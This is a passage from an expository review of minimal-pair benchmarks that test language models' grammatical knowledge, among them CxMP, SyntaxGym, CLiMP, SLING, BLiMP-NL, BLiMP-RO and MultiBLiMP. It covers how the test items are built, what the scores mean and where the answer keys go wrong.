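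Sentence pairs with the same label can also be much easier in one test set than in another. GPT-2 scored 95.1% on PoSH-Bench's islands and 70.6% on BLiMP's. Yang and colleagues used a smaller version of GPT-2 than Warstadt and colleagues, who had found that size made little difference to the model's BLiMP scores. The gap must therefore come mostly from the choice of islands, templates and words.

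The *wanna* pairs show how hard it is to isolate a rule with only two sentences. Yang and colleagues changed the question word rather than comparing *want to* with *wanna*, because *want to* is much more frequent and the comparison would favour it. But *who* also fits badly with *laugh* because one cannot laugh a person, so a model could pass by linking *when* with *laugh*, without having learned anything about contraction. Ruling this out would require also testing *Who do you want to laugh?* and *When do you want to laugh?*, making four sentences per item. Yang and colleagues suspect that models trained on Wikipedia, which seldom contains *wanna*, do rely on such associations.

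### CxMP: what a construction means

In all the pairs so far, one sentence is unacceptable. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) uses minimal pairs to test whether a model understands an acceptable sentence. It draws on Construction Grammar, a school of linguistics that treats a grammatical pattern as having a meaning of its own, as a word does. In *He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma*, a reader can infer from *let alone* that helping Emma is harder than helping Lisa, without knowing anything about either woman.

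Each item begins with a sentence like this one and continues with either *Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa* or the same statement with the names swapped. Both continuations are grammatical. The model is right if it gives the whole text a higher probability, averaged per token, with the true continuation.

The nine constructions range from fixed phrases to abstract patterns:

- **Let alone:** *He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma*
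- **Comparative correlative:** *The harder you work, the stronger you become*
- **Way-manner:** *He pushed his way into the room*
- **Causative *with*:** one person covers another with a coat
- **Conative:** *She kicked at the ball*, which leaves open whether she hit it
- **Ditransitive:** one person buys another a gift
- **Caused motion:** one person pulls another out of the water
- **Resultative:** one person pushes another awake
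- **Intransitive motion:** one person runs into another

Oba and Sugawara wrote the patterns, and GPT-5 filled the slots. They kept only items in which a language model judged that the sentence and its continuation matched in meaning, and they also inspected the data themselves. Most items come in versions with common nouns, women's names, men's names and labels like *Name B*, and in versions with the two participants exchanged. A model that always picks the teacher as the one who teaches will therefore get one of the two versions wrong. The finished set has about 43,000 pairs.

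The pattern still determines the phenomenon label, but the correct answer now depends on a claim about meaning. Three native speakers judged each of 896 items, and the majority agreed with the key on 96.7%. The exception was the conative, at only 67.9%. Many people evidently thought it was clear whether *She kicked at the ball* means that she hit it, or found the question odd. A model's score on this construction is hard to interpret because the key is in doubt for about a third of the items.

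Small models trained on about as much language as a child encounters scored near chance. RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, averaged 67.4%, and GPT-2-medium 53.7%. Larger models did better on most constructions, but Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still struggled with some. GPT-5 was accurate on most, but it had written the sentences, so its score is not an independent check on the test set. It was also tested with prompts, because its probabilities aren't available.

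Oba and Sugawara then tested OLMo 2 on both CxMP and BLiMP, using copies of the model that its developers had released from many points in its training. The BLiMP score reached about 80% after some 50 billion tokens and rose only a point or two over the trillions that followed, while the CxMP score kept rising until the end. The gap between the original and the exchanged versions, which reflects the use of shortcuts, was small at first, when the model was more or less guessing, then grew, and then shrank as the answers improved.

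Finally, Oba and Sugawara replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words in four constructions with invented words, so that only the sentence pattern could convey meaning. An earlier experiment by Edward Kako had shown that people can work out a good deal from sentences like *The rom gorped the blickit to the dax*. Llama 70B's scores dropped sharply on all four constructions, to only slightly above chance. The drop was smaller for caused motion and intransitive motion, the two patterns that keep an informative preposition. Oba and Sugawara contrast this with people's success, but didn't test people on their own items in this form. They acknowledge that such unnatural sentences may make a model look less competent than it is.

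## Test suites with several conditions per item

If two sentences differ in a word, a difference in reading time may come from the grammar or from the word itself. Psychologists who study reading usually avoid this problem, which the *wanna* pairs share, by writing each sentence in several versions, called conditions, and comparing reading times at the same word in all of them. In 2020 Hu, Gauthier and colleagues used this design to test language models on a wide range of syntax. They replaced reading time with surprisal, which is related to it because people read a word more slowly when it is more surprising. A model passes an item only if several predicted differences all appear.

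### A garden-path sentence in four versions

*The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home* is grammatical, but most readers misread it at first. They take *kicked* as the main verb until they reach *found* and realize that somebody kicked the child. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence.

Replacing *kicked* with *forgotten* prevents the mistake, because *forgotten* cannot be a main verb on its own (the past tense is *forgot*). Adding *who was* also prevents it, because those words mark the start of a relative clause. Making neither change, either one, or both gives four versions of the item. The table shows surprisals at *found*, in bits, for two imaginary models.

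| Version | Text up to the measured word | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *The child kicked in the chaos found* | 14 | 14 |
| B | *The child forgotten in the chaos found* | 10 | 12 |
| C | *The child who was kicked in the chaos found* | 9 | 11 |
| D | *The child who was forgotten in the chaos found* | 8 | 9 |

A model has to meet three criteria:

1. S(A) > S(B), because *forgotten* removes the ambiguity.
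2. S(A) > S(C), because *who was* removes it too.
3. S(A) − S(B) > S(C) − S(D), because changing the verb should help less when *who was* has already made the structure clear.

The third criterion is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is also made. Model 1 meets it, since changing the verb lowers surprisal by 4 bits without *who was* but by only 1 bit with those words. Model 2 meets the first two criteria, but changing the verb lowers its surprisal by 2 bits in both cases, so it fails the item.

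Model 2 may have learned that *found* often follows *forgotten*, since people find things they have forgotten, and that *found* is slightly more likely after *who was*. Suppose its surprisal at *found* is a sum, b + v + r, where b is a constant, v is the surprisal added by *kicked* and r is the surprisal added by leaving out *who was*. Then S(A) − S(B) = v and S(C) − S(D) = v, so the interaction is zero whatever the values of v and r. If the test had used only A and B, this model would have passed.

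A 5-gram model can never meet the second criterion. It predicts *found* from only the four preceding words, which are *kicked in the chaos* in both A and C, so it gives *found* the same surprisal in both. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues designed most of their suites so that a 5-gram model cannot do better than chance.

All four versions are grammatical. A garden-path suite tests whether a model's predictions go wrong where a reader's do, which a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences cannot test.

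### Passing by chance

A random model meets one inequality half the time and two independent inequalities a quarter of the time. Most suites have a criterion of this kind, and chance accuracy is about 25% overall.

The exact chance rate depends on the suite. Four surprisals can fall in 24 orders. The first two garden-path criteria require version A to be above both B and C, which is true in eight of those orders. In six of the eight, the interaction follows automatically, and in the other two it depends on the size of the gaps. Chance is therefore between 25% and 33%, although the paper's appendix puts it below 25%. For the suites on NPIs such as *any*, which have three inequalities, 5 of the 24 orders pass, or 21%, whereas the appendix gives 5/32, or 16%.

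Requiring two inequalities also penalises a model that always prefers the same verb form. In an agreement item, *knows* must be more probable than *know* after *The farmer near the clerks*, and *know* more probable than *knows* after *The farmers near the clerk*. A model with a fixed preference gets half of each item right, so it fails every item. (The appendix gives such a model 50%, which would be its score if each half counted separately.) Reflexive pronoun items compare the same pronoun in two contexts. *Herself* must be more probable after *The author next to the senators hurt* than after *The authors next to the senator hurt*, so the frequency of *herself* cancels out.

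### Why islands need four sentences

Warstadt and colleagues recommend the same kind of design for islands, the hardest phenomenon in their BLiMP. They argue that choosing between two sentences does not support strong conclusions about how a model represents question words and their gaps. A complete test, they say, varies both the presence of an island and the attempt to move something out of it.

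Take the clause after *wonder whether*, which many speakers treat as an island. Four sentences would be needed:

| | Nothing moved | Question word moved |
|---|---|---|
| No island | *You think that Ann bought a car* | *What do you think that Ann bought?* |
| Island | *You wonder whether Ann bought a car* | *What do you wonder whether Ann bought?* |

If the test had only the two questions, a model could prefer the one with *think that* because those words are more common. Moving a question word also lowers a sentence's probability, even when the word doesn't leave an island. The island effect is the further drop from moving the word out of an island, after subtracting the effects of word frequency and movement. Ethan Wilcox and colleagues had already tested islands this way in 2018, but the appendix to the paper by Hu, Gauthier and colleagues describes no island suite.

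### Circuits as labels

The paper has 34 suites, most with 20 to 30 items, and 33 of the suites come from earlier studies. The phenomenon labels have two levels. Each suite tests one construction, and the suites form six groups, called circuits, based on the kind of processing the constructions need.

| Circuit | Suites | Constructions | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3 | Verbs after a distracting noun | Match two words in number |
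| Licensing | 10 | NPIs (4), reflexive pronouns (6) | Check that an earlier word, in the right position, permits a later one |
| Garden-path effects | 6 | Relative clauses without *who was* (2), *As the ship crossed the waters remained blue* (4) | Give up a wrong analysis |
| Gross syntactic expectation | 4 | Sentences that open with *after*, *because* and so on | Expect a main clause |
| Center embedding | 2 | *The painting that the artist painted deteriorated* | Match subjects and verbs in reverse order |
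| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | Question words and their gaps (6), pseudo-clefts (2) | Connect words that are far apart in the structure |

These add up to 33. The missing suite may be the one in a seventh class, "other", which *GiLT* (2026) leaves out of its averages because it contains only one sentence.

Grouping constructions into one circuit implies that a model handles them all in a similar way. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested a similar idea inside open models. They copied the activity of one component from a run on one sentence into a run on its partner and checked whether the prediction changed. Seven constructions with a question word or other filler relied on the same few components. Eight contexts that permit *any* or *ever*, such as questions, conditionals and superlatives, showed no common mechanism.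 These results support part of the long-distance circuit and count against treating licensing as one process, although the 2020 NPI suites use only *no* and vary much less than these eight contexts.

The criteria also involve judgement. A pseudo-cleft such as *What the worker did was board the plane* creates an expectation of a verb phrase, while *What the worker repaired was* creates an expectation of a noun phrase. The criterion adds the surprisals of the two bad versions and requires the sum to exceed that of the two good ones. It doesn't test each expectation separately because *What the worker did was the plane* is just about possible if *did* means "fixed". The center-embedding suites have only two conditions and one inequality. A model that has learned only that artists paint would pass the example in the table.

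### Coverage measured against a textbook

BLiMP's builders also consulted syntax textbooks, but Hu, Gauthier and colleagues measured how much of one their suites covered. They took the list of ideas, rules and constraints at the end of each chapter of Andrew Carnie's *Syntax* and kept the entries that describe observable facts and don't presuppose a particular theory. This left 47 phenomena, of which the suites covered 16 (34%), including at least one in 11 of the 15 chapters. The researchers did not count the last two chapters, which present other theories of grammar.

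Even 34% overstates coverage, because a phenomenon counts as covered if a model needs it to succeed on some suite, even if no suite is about it. "Parts of speech" counts, for instance, because the pseudo-cleft suites require a model to distinguish nouns from verbs. The figure also doesn't measure depth, since a phenomenon with one suite counts as much as one with six.

### Model type and amount of data

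For their main experiment, the researchers trained five types of model on four samples of newspaper text, of about 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words. Each sample contained the smaller ones. The types were:

- a 5-gram model
- an LSTM
- an ON-LSTM, a version with a built-in bias towards nested structure
- an RNNG, which learns to produce each sentence together with its phrase structure, from trees supplied by a parser
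- GPT-2, retrained from scratch

They also tested five ready-made models, including the original GPT-2.

The 5-gram model never did noticeably better than chance. The largest GPT-2 did best among the neural models, scoring more than twice as high as the worst, an LSTM.

Perplexity did not predict these scores well. The RNNG had a higher (worse) perplexity than the LSTM on newspaper text at every sample size (69.6 against 57.1 on the largest), but it did clearly better on the suites. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2020) found a similar mismatch in *Explicitly Modeling Syntax in Language Models with Incremental Parsing*, which introduced a model that parses as it reads. On the 14-million-word sample, that model had a lower perplexity than GPT-2 (32.0 against 37.0) but scored lower on the suites.

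The type of language model affected the scores more than the amount of training data did, though both had an effect. In a statistical model of the scores, leaving out the type gave a moderately worse fit than leaving out the amount of data (AIC of −574 against −581, where lower is better). More data helped most on agreement, where models trained on 1 million words did badly, and made little difference within most other circuits. BLiMP's builders had concluded that training data mattered most.

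GPT-2 retrained on 42 million words matched the original GPT-2, which had seen about 200 times as much text, but this is weak evidence that the type of network can make up for data. The retrained models took their list of word pieces from the original, so they benefited indirectly from its much larger training text. When the researchers retrained GPT-2 on whole words, its perplexity remained good but its suite score fell sharply. The comparison between the RNNG and the LSTM is better evidence, since both used whole words from the same samples, though the RNNG also had the parser's trees.

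Licensing differed from the other circuits in that most models did badly on it and the type of network made little difference. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the second word is optional. A verb must eventually follow its subject, but nothing requires *any* or *herself* to appear after *No managers* or *The author*, so the training text gives a model fewer chances to learn to expect it.

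### The same suite with extra words

Five suites have a second version that adds a phrase or clause before the measured word. For example, *the waters* becomes *the waters of the Atlantic Ocean*. The addition doesn't affect the grammar, so a drop in the score shows that the model has trouble keeping the structure in memory or relies on nearby words. The largest GPT-2 was almost perfect on the original versions and scored no lower on the longer ones. The RNNG's scores changed less than the ON-LSTM's.

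Comparing short and long versions of the same item measures the effect of distance more cleanly than comparing two phenomena, because everything else about the item stays the same. The three agreement suites have no short version, so every item in the agreement circuit has a distracting noun. Four of BLiMP's six subject-verb agreement paradigms have no distracting noun, so its agreement score measures an easier skill.

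### SyntaxGym

*SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) turned this design into a public platform. Each suite is a table with a row for each condition of an item and a column for each region of the sentence, such as the subject or the main verb. The builder writes predictions as inequalities between the surprisals of regions and can join them with "and" or "or". Linguists could write suites in a web browser, and engineers could submit models in a standard package. The site then ran every model on every suite.

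The sentences were written by hand because the effect of a garden path depends on fine details of word choice and plausibility that are hard to put in a template. This keeps the suites small. GPT-2 passed 22 of 28 items in one garden-path suite, so each item is worth 3.6 percentage points. Gauthier and colleagues also planned to add human results as a reference. Without them, the criteria come from linguistic theory and earlier experiments, and it is unknown how many items an average reader would pass.

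Kumon and Yanaka object to some of the suites on questions and gaps. One suite compares the surprisal of *the businessman* after *You remember who* and after *You remember that*. The version with *who* is supposed to be ungrammatical because no gap follows, but nothing is wrong at that point, since the sentence could continue as *You remember who the businessman showed the presentation to*. The objection is fair if the suite is taken as a test of grammaticality judgements. The suite can still show the weaker result that *who* leads a model to expect a gap.

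### A Spanish version

Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models*, adapted 11 of the English suites to Spanish and wrote 15 new ones. They dropped the suites with sentences like *The child kicked*, because that ambiguity doesn't exist in Spanish. Spanish does have the other garden path. In *Mientras ella leía sus manuscritos se volaron* ("While she read her manuscripts flew away"), the manuscripts at first seem to be what she read.

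Some of the new suites cover agreement in gender as well as number. In these, surprisal should be lowest for an adjective that matches its noun in both, higher for one mismatch and highest for two. Others cover the subjunctive, and a seventh circuit, linearization, covers word order. Spanish allows *Compró un libro Ana* ("Ana bought a book", with the subject last) but not *¿Qué Ana compró?* ("What Ana bought?"). All the models scored low on this circuit, perhaps because the suites follow literary usage in Spain, while the training text contained too few such sentences or came from Latin America.

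The models were related to BERT, which normally uses the words on both sides of a gap, so the researchers hid everything to the right of the word they were scoring. XLM-R, a multilingual model, averaged 71.8% in English and 78.5% in Spanish, while multilingual BERT averaged 77.6% and 72.3%. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues conclude that multilingual models do not generalise equally well in both languages. The English and Spanish test sets have different items, so the comparison between languages is rough.

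They also found English agreement surprisingly hard for models, and suggest that models learn structure better from languages with many word endings. A simpler explanation is that the English suites are harder. All three English agreement suites contain a distracting noun, while several of the Spanish ones test adjacent words, such as an article and its noun.

### Later uses and recent results

Researchers who build syntax into language models have used the suites most, and their results show how noisy scores on small suites are. For *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers*, Hu, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style model on 9 billion tokens of web text. On agreement, the small model scored 78.95% (45 of 57 items) and the medium one 64.91% (37 of 57), so the 14-point drop comes from eight items. The researchers warn of the large variance.

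Their overall scores also depend on how they weight the circuits. They average the six circuits equally, so the two center-embedding suites count as much as the ten licensing suites, and the small model scores higher than the medium model, 83.3% to 83.0%. If each circuit is weighted by its number of suites, the medium model scores higher, 80.8% to 80.6%.

The largest recent comparison is by Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*. They trained ordinary models and models that see each sentence with labelled brackets marking its phrases. The scores on the suites, in percent, were:

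| Parameters | Training text | Ordinary model | Model with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 billion tokens of news | 69.8 | 81.4 |
| 500 million | The same | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| 1 billion | About 100 billion tokens of educational web pages | 88.0 | 90.0 |

The advantage of the brackets shrinks from 11.6 points to 1.9, so the 2020 finding that the type of model matters more than data seems to hold mainly for small models trained on little text. An ordinary network that is large enough and trained on enough text learns most of what the suites test. The gross syntactic expectation circuit hardly distinguishes models any more, since even the small model that Hu, Ji and colleagues trained on Wikipedia alone scored 97.8% on it.

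A high score on the suites doesn't guarantee a better model in other respects. At 1 billion parameters, the model with brackets had the best results on both the suites and BLiMP, but it averaged 53.6% on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.8% for a model with meaningless tokens in place of brackets. The second model scored only 86.6% on the suites.

The suites and BLiMP can also show very different gains from the same change to a model. *GiLT* reports that a network with added information about grammatical relations scored 7.6 points above its baseline on the suites, but only 0.6 points above it on a tenth of BLiMP. The suites have so few items that part of the larger gain could be luck.

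Some researchers reuse the sentences from these suites without the design that compares conditions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) sorts the conditions into acceptable and unacceptable. Its lists contain no garden-path conditions, which have no unacceptable version. They also class *The minister praised the building, it started to rain* as unacceptable, although Hu, Gauthier and colleagues marked such sentences only as marginal. When each sentence has its own yes-or-no label, researchers can no longer measure the interaction, which protects against effects of single words.

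Even with the full design, an inequality tests only the direction of an effect, not its size. A model passes the garden-path item even if *found* is only slightly more surprising in version A, where people may find it much harder to read. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that surprisals from recent models severely underestimate how much such sentences slow people down. After further training on garden-path sentences, the models could account for human reading times on both those sentences and ordinary text.

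## Sets for other languages, written by hand or extracted from treebanks

Anyone who builds minimal pairs for another language has to revise BLiMP's list of 12 phenomena, as Pérez-Mayos and colleagues had to revise the English suites for Spanish. Test builders can write the sentences by hand, fill in templates, or take real sentences from a treebank (a collection of text that linguists have annotated with grammatical structure) and put an error into each one.

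### Chinese: a translated word list

*CLiMP* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses BLiMP's method and a Mandarin translation of its word list, but could not keep most of its phenomena. Mandarin verbs don't agree with their subjects, and words change form very little, so BLiMP's paradigms on subject-verb agreement and irregular verbs don't apply. CLiMP has 16 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, compared with BLiMP's 67 paradigms. CLiMP's paradigms cover nine phenomena from a Chinese grammar book, of which only anaphor agreement, binding and filler-gap dependencies are also in BLiMP.

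The additions include classifiers, words that Mandarin requires between a number and a noun. For example, "art gallery" takes the classifier for institutions, but the bad sentence uses the one for lengths. Another addition is the *bǎ* construction, which moves the object in front of the verb. The bad sentences replace *bǎ* with the passive marker *bèi*, so a sentence about a man throwing away a bike becomes one about a bike throwing away a man.

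Mandarin doesn't move question words to the front of the sentence, so Xiang and colleagues redefined the filler-gap category using topicalization, as in *The library, I have driven to this place*.

Native speakers chose the intended sentence 95.8% of the time. A Chinese version of BERT scored 81.8%, and LSTMs and 5-gram models scored between 56% and 66%. BERT was close to people on classifiers, but it got only 69.0% on *bǎ* and 62.4% on filler-gap pairs. All 11 models scored between 49% and 52% on binding (BERT got 50.8%), about what a model would get by always choosing the same pronoun. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models are better at learning which neighbouring words go together than at learning hierarchical structure.

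Song, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *SLING*, blame much of this on errors in the pairs. They read the first 50 *bǎ* pairs and found six with reversed labels, at least nine with two acceptable sentences, and four that make no sense. One pair marks a sentence meaning *The report relocated the university* as good and one meaning *The report was relocated by the university* as bad. The translated word list did not record which nouns can perform a verb's action and which can undergo it.

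They found faults in other categories too. Some reflexive pairs have subjects like *Ye Zi*, a name that, like *Alex*, can belong to a man or a woman. The filler-gap template produced sentences like *Door, I bought this thing*, which has no gap. BLiMP's list has six entries for the forms of *buy*, most of which are the same word in Mandarin. Without such repeats, CLiMP's vocabulary has 1,272 words (230 of them names), not the 3,456 that Xiang and colleagues reported.

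Xiang and colleagues had checked a sample with native speakers, and the majority vote matched the key on 97.1% of the pairs. But a pair can pass a majority vote even when both sentences are acceptable, if slightly more than half of the judges prefer the intended one. Individual judgements matched the key least often on *bǎ* (85.0%), which was a sign that those pairs might be faulty.

Song and colleagues built their own set by searching a treebank of 132,080 Chinese sentences for the phrases they needed. To test classifiers, for example, a program listed every classifier that occurs with each noun, then built the good phrase with a classifier from the list and the bad phrase with one from outside it. The set has 38 paradigms and nearly 12,000 different words. Native speakers got 97.1% of the pairs right, this time with almost perfect agreement between individuals (Fleiss's kappa of 0.88).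 Eighteen language models averaged 69.7%, and the best, again a Chinese BERT, scored 84.8%. A different model had come first on CLiMP, so flaws in a set can change which model looks best, although the two sets also test different phenomena.

SLING does not cover the *bǎ* construction or the passive. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) introduces a later set that covers both, with 118 paradigms in 15 phenomena.

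### Dutch: ten pairs by hand and ninety by ChatGPT

Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues (2025) chose the phenomena for *BLiMP-NL* by going through all seven volumes of *The Syntax of Dutch* instead of adapting the English list. They listed more than 25 phenomena and 200 paradigms, and included 84 paradigms from 22 phenomena in the set.

Suijkerbuijk and colleagues kept only paradigms with a clear critical region, the one to four words where the bad sentence becomes unacceptable. These words, and at least one word before them, had to be identical in both sentences. They probably chose such strict conditions because they also measured how long people take to read each word, and reading times are easiest to compare on the same word.

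The label "anaphor agreement" covers different kinds of pairs in BLiMP and BLiMP-NL. A BLiMP pair has two different reflexives after the same subject, while a BLiMP-NL pair keeps the reflexive and changes the subject, as in *Ik bekijk de foto van mezelf* ("I look at the photo of myself") and *Wij bekijken de foto van mezelf* ("We look at the photo of myself"). The frequency of *mezelf* therefore doesn't affect the comparison, but the two sentences mean different things, so surprisal at *mezelf* is a fairer measure for such a pair than whole-sentence probability.

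Subject-verb agreement, which has six paradigms in BLiMP, is not among the 22 headings. The usual pair for it (*annoy* against *annoys*) breaks the condition, because the verb that changes is also where the sentence goes wrong. New headings include verb second, the rule that the verb of a Dutch main clause comes second. A sentence can therefore start with *Vorig jaar heeft Roos* ("Last year has Roos") but not with *Vorig jaar Roos heeft*.

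Suijkerbuijk and colleagues wrote ten pairs per paradigm by hand and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, produce 90 more from them. They then read all 7,560 generated pairs and corrected them where necessary. They chose this method over templates, which take a lot of work to write carefully and still need checking for nonsense.

When experts write every sentence pair by hand, they usually produce no more than about ten per phenomenon, so a single pair changes a model's score on that phenomenon by about ten percentage points. Swedish and Norwegian sets pair real errors by language learners with the corrected sentences, but these cover only the grammar that learners find hard. Treebanks supply varied sentences with little effort, but only for constructions that occur in them, and a large model may have been trained on the same sentences.

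### Quebec French, Irish and Italian

*QFrBLiMP* (2025) has 1,761 pairs covering 20 phenomena, extracted from existing examples in articles of advice by Quebec's French-language office. The office publishes 2,667 of these articles, in which linguists illustrate correct usage in green and errors in red.

The answer key therefore records what an official body recommends, which may differ from what native speakers find acceptable. A model that has learned how people in Quebec write could fail a pair for that reason. The builders also collected native speakers' judgements. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reuses these judgements and the Dutch ratings to test how well language models can check pairs.

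*Irish-BLiMP* (2025) contains 1,020 pairs written by hand for 11 features of Irish grammar, or about 93 per feature. It is meant to support an endangered language and to draw attention to the bias of models trained mostly on larger languages. *Language models assessment through linguistically motivated contrasts* (Bressan, Barbini and colleagues, 2026) presents BLiMP-IT, an Italian set that draws on generative linguistics and psycholinguistics. Like PoSH-Bench, it is meant to provide evidence on the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

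### Romanian: ten domains and two kinds of pair

Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, started from the English and Dutch lists and adapted them to Romanian, ending with 50 phenomena in ten domains. Several domains have no counterpart in BLiMP:

- **Differential object marking:** Romanian puts *pe* before some direct objects, depending partly on whether they are animate and specific.
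- **Clitics:** short pronouns attach to the verb in a fixed order, and only some combinations are possible.
- **Null subjects:** speakers normally leave out a subject pronoun unless they want contrast or emphasis.
- **Mood:** Romanian often uses a subjunctive where French or Spanish would use an infinitive.

Unlike in English, a negative word like *nimeni* ("nobody") also needs the negation *nu*, as in *Nimeni nu a venit* ("Nobody came", literally "Nobody not has come").

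The table shows how three of BLiMP's categories fared in the Chinese, Dutch and Romanian sets, and what the builders added.

| | CLiMP (Mandarin) | BLiMP-NL (Dutch) | BLiMP-RO (Romanian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | None | No heading | One kind of agreement among several, such as case and participles |
| Filler-gap dependencies and islands | Topicalization only | Five headings, including relative clauses and parasitic gaps | Part of "word order and movement", with five kinds of island |
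| *Any* and *ever* | None | No heading | No heading, but negative concord |
| Examples of additions | Classifiers, *bǎ*, verb-like prepositions (coverbs) | Verb second, crossing dependencies | Clitics, object marking, null subjects, mood |

In most of Popa and colleagues' pairs, one sentence is ungrammatical. In the other 20, mainly on mood and null subjects, both sentences are grammatical but one is much more natural. People chose the intended sentence 97.1% of the time on these 20 pairs and 96% on the rest. A forced choice therefore can't show whether people reject the other sentence or merely like it less, so the test's builders have to decide that themselves.

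Linguists wrote about ten pairs per phenomenon, and 493 passed checking. At least 50 native speakers judged each one. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, then wrote 6,000 more pairs from a few examples. Two or three people judged each of these, and Popa and colleagues kept the 5,942 on which all the judges agreed.

The generated pairs are cheaper to produce, but they are easier for large models. EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, got 82% of the linguists' items right and 91% of the generated ones. Perhaps language models tend to write sentences to which other language models assign high probability. For the small models that Popa and colleagues trained, scores on the two sets differed by at most 3.9 points. Since there are 12 generated pairs for each handwritten one, a combined score mostly reflects the generated set.

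### Training on children's videos and books

Popa and colleagues used the pairs to study how much Romanian a model learns from a small amount of text. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT from scratch on two datasets, five times in each condition. One dataset was the captions of 5,356 videos for children, about 10 million words. The other was the Romanian part of BabyBabelLM, a collection of speech to children, children's books and subtitles.

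To correct a sentence's log-probability for rare words and length, they subtracted the log-probability its tokens would have based on frequency alone, then divided the result by the number of tokens.

Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text. Each tenfold increase in captions added 8.6 percentage points for GPT-2 and 9.1 for GPT-BERT, or about 2.6 to 2.7 points per doubling. Models with more text also get more training steps, so Popa and colleagues gave models trained on 1 million words as many steps as those trained on 10 million. The models with more text were still ahead by 10.1 points (GPT-2) and 6.7 points (GPT-BERT).

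Training GPT-2 on 10 million words of captions instead of 1 million raised its score by 17.8 points on negation but by only 4.8 points on binding, from 53.7% to 58.5%.

The source of the training text also affected scores. At 1 million words, models trained on BabyBabelLM beat those trained on captions by 5.4 points (GPT-2) and 3.9 points (GPT-BERT). With equal samples of about 239,000 words, models trained on books or on subtitles scored about 4 points higher than those trained on captions, while models trained on transcripts of speech to children scored much lower. Some of the advantage over captions, including that of books, may come from vocabulary rather than grammar, since the BabyBabelLM sample contains 65.9% of the words in the test pairs and the captions contain 58.7%.

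### Agreement pairs from Wikipedia

Large-scale extraction from real text began with Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. A program searched Wikipedia for present-tense verbs, noted whether each was singular or plural, and cut the sentence off just before it. The model then had to predict the number of the missing verb after, for instance, *The keys to the cabinet*. This gave about 1.35 million items, which nobody had to write or judge because the correct answer is the form the writer used. Linzen and colleagues needed a parser only afterwards, to sort the items by the nouns between subject and verb.

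An LSTM trained directly on this task made errors on 0.83% of the test items. But a network that saw only the nouns before the verb was wrong on only 4.2 to 4.5%, so the nouns alone are enough to predict about 95% of agreement in Wikipedia. The difficult items have attractors, such as *cabinet* in the example. The LSTM's error rate rose to about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and to 17.6% when there were four attractors.

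Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. An LSTM of the same size got 6.78% of all items wrong and did worse than chance on the items with the most attractors. A Google model with about a billion parameters was wrong on 28.5% of a sample of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training on next-word prediction was not enough to learn such dependencies. Results from much larger models have since weakened this conclusion. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gets 99% of the English agreement pairs in MultiBLiMP right, although recent models still lose many points on BLiMP's items with attractors.

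Even a large amount of ordinary text contains few hard cases. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) found only 347 sentences with four attractors in the Wikipedia data. It extended the agreement test to four languages and replaced the content words of treebank sentences with random words of the same part of speech. The resulting sentences are nonsense but still grammatical, so a model can't rely on the likely meaning. In Italian, the accuracy of both the LSTM and the human judges fell as the number of attractors rose, and it fell more steeply in the nonsense sentences.

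Answers extracted from a text also reflect its writers' habits. One Wikipedia sentence reads *5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy*, where the writer treats the paragraphs as a single quantity, and a model that gives *are* a higher probability is marked wrong. Changing a verb from singular to plural doesn't always make a sentence ungrammatical, since some dialects of English allow both *the group is* and *the group are*.

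### How MultiBLiMP makes a pair

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) applies one four-step extraction procedure to many languages, using two resources. Universal Dependencies is a collection of treebanks for 168 languages with a shared annotation system. UniMorph lists inflected word forms with their grammatical features, so a program can look up, for example, that *saw* is both the past tense of *see* and a singular noun.

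1. **Extract.** A program finds every verb with a subject in the treebanks. It skips sentences with typing errors or foreign words, and subjects joined by *and*, whose number can be unclear.
2. **Validate.** It checks whether the language really requires agreement.
3. **Inflect.** It looks up another form of the same verb, such as *walk* for *walks*, and substitutes it to make the bad sentence. One sentence can give several pairs, since *He is* can become *He are* or *He am*.
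4. **Balance.** It keeps at most 100 pairs for each combination of language, type of agreement, feature value and word order.

The validation step matters most, because Jumelet and colleagues could not ask native speakers of every language. They estimated

P(verb has value x | subject has value x, word order)

from the treebanks, where x is a value such as "plural". In a language with strict agreement this probability is close to 1. With a plural subject before the verb, 98.9% of Dutch verbs are plural but only 16.1% of Turkish verbs, because Turkish marks the plural on the verb optionally. A pair with a Turkish singular verb as the "bad" sentence would penalise models for preferring the more common form. Singular subjects are different, since 97.5% of their verbs are singular in Turkish, so the program can use agreement in that direction.

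A statistical test then checks whether the probability is reliably above or below 0.9. If it is reliably above, agreement counts as certain, and if it is reliably below, the program discards the condition. If the test is inconclusive, the program keeps the condition and labels it "uncertain". For 14 of the 101 languages, the test did not confirm agreement in any condition, so scores for those languages need caution.

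Some rules also depend on more than word order. French participles agree with the subject after *être* (*elles sont montées*) but not after *avoir* (*elles ont monté*), and the test does not distinguish the two cases.

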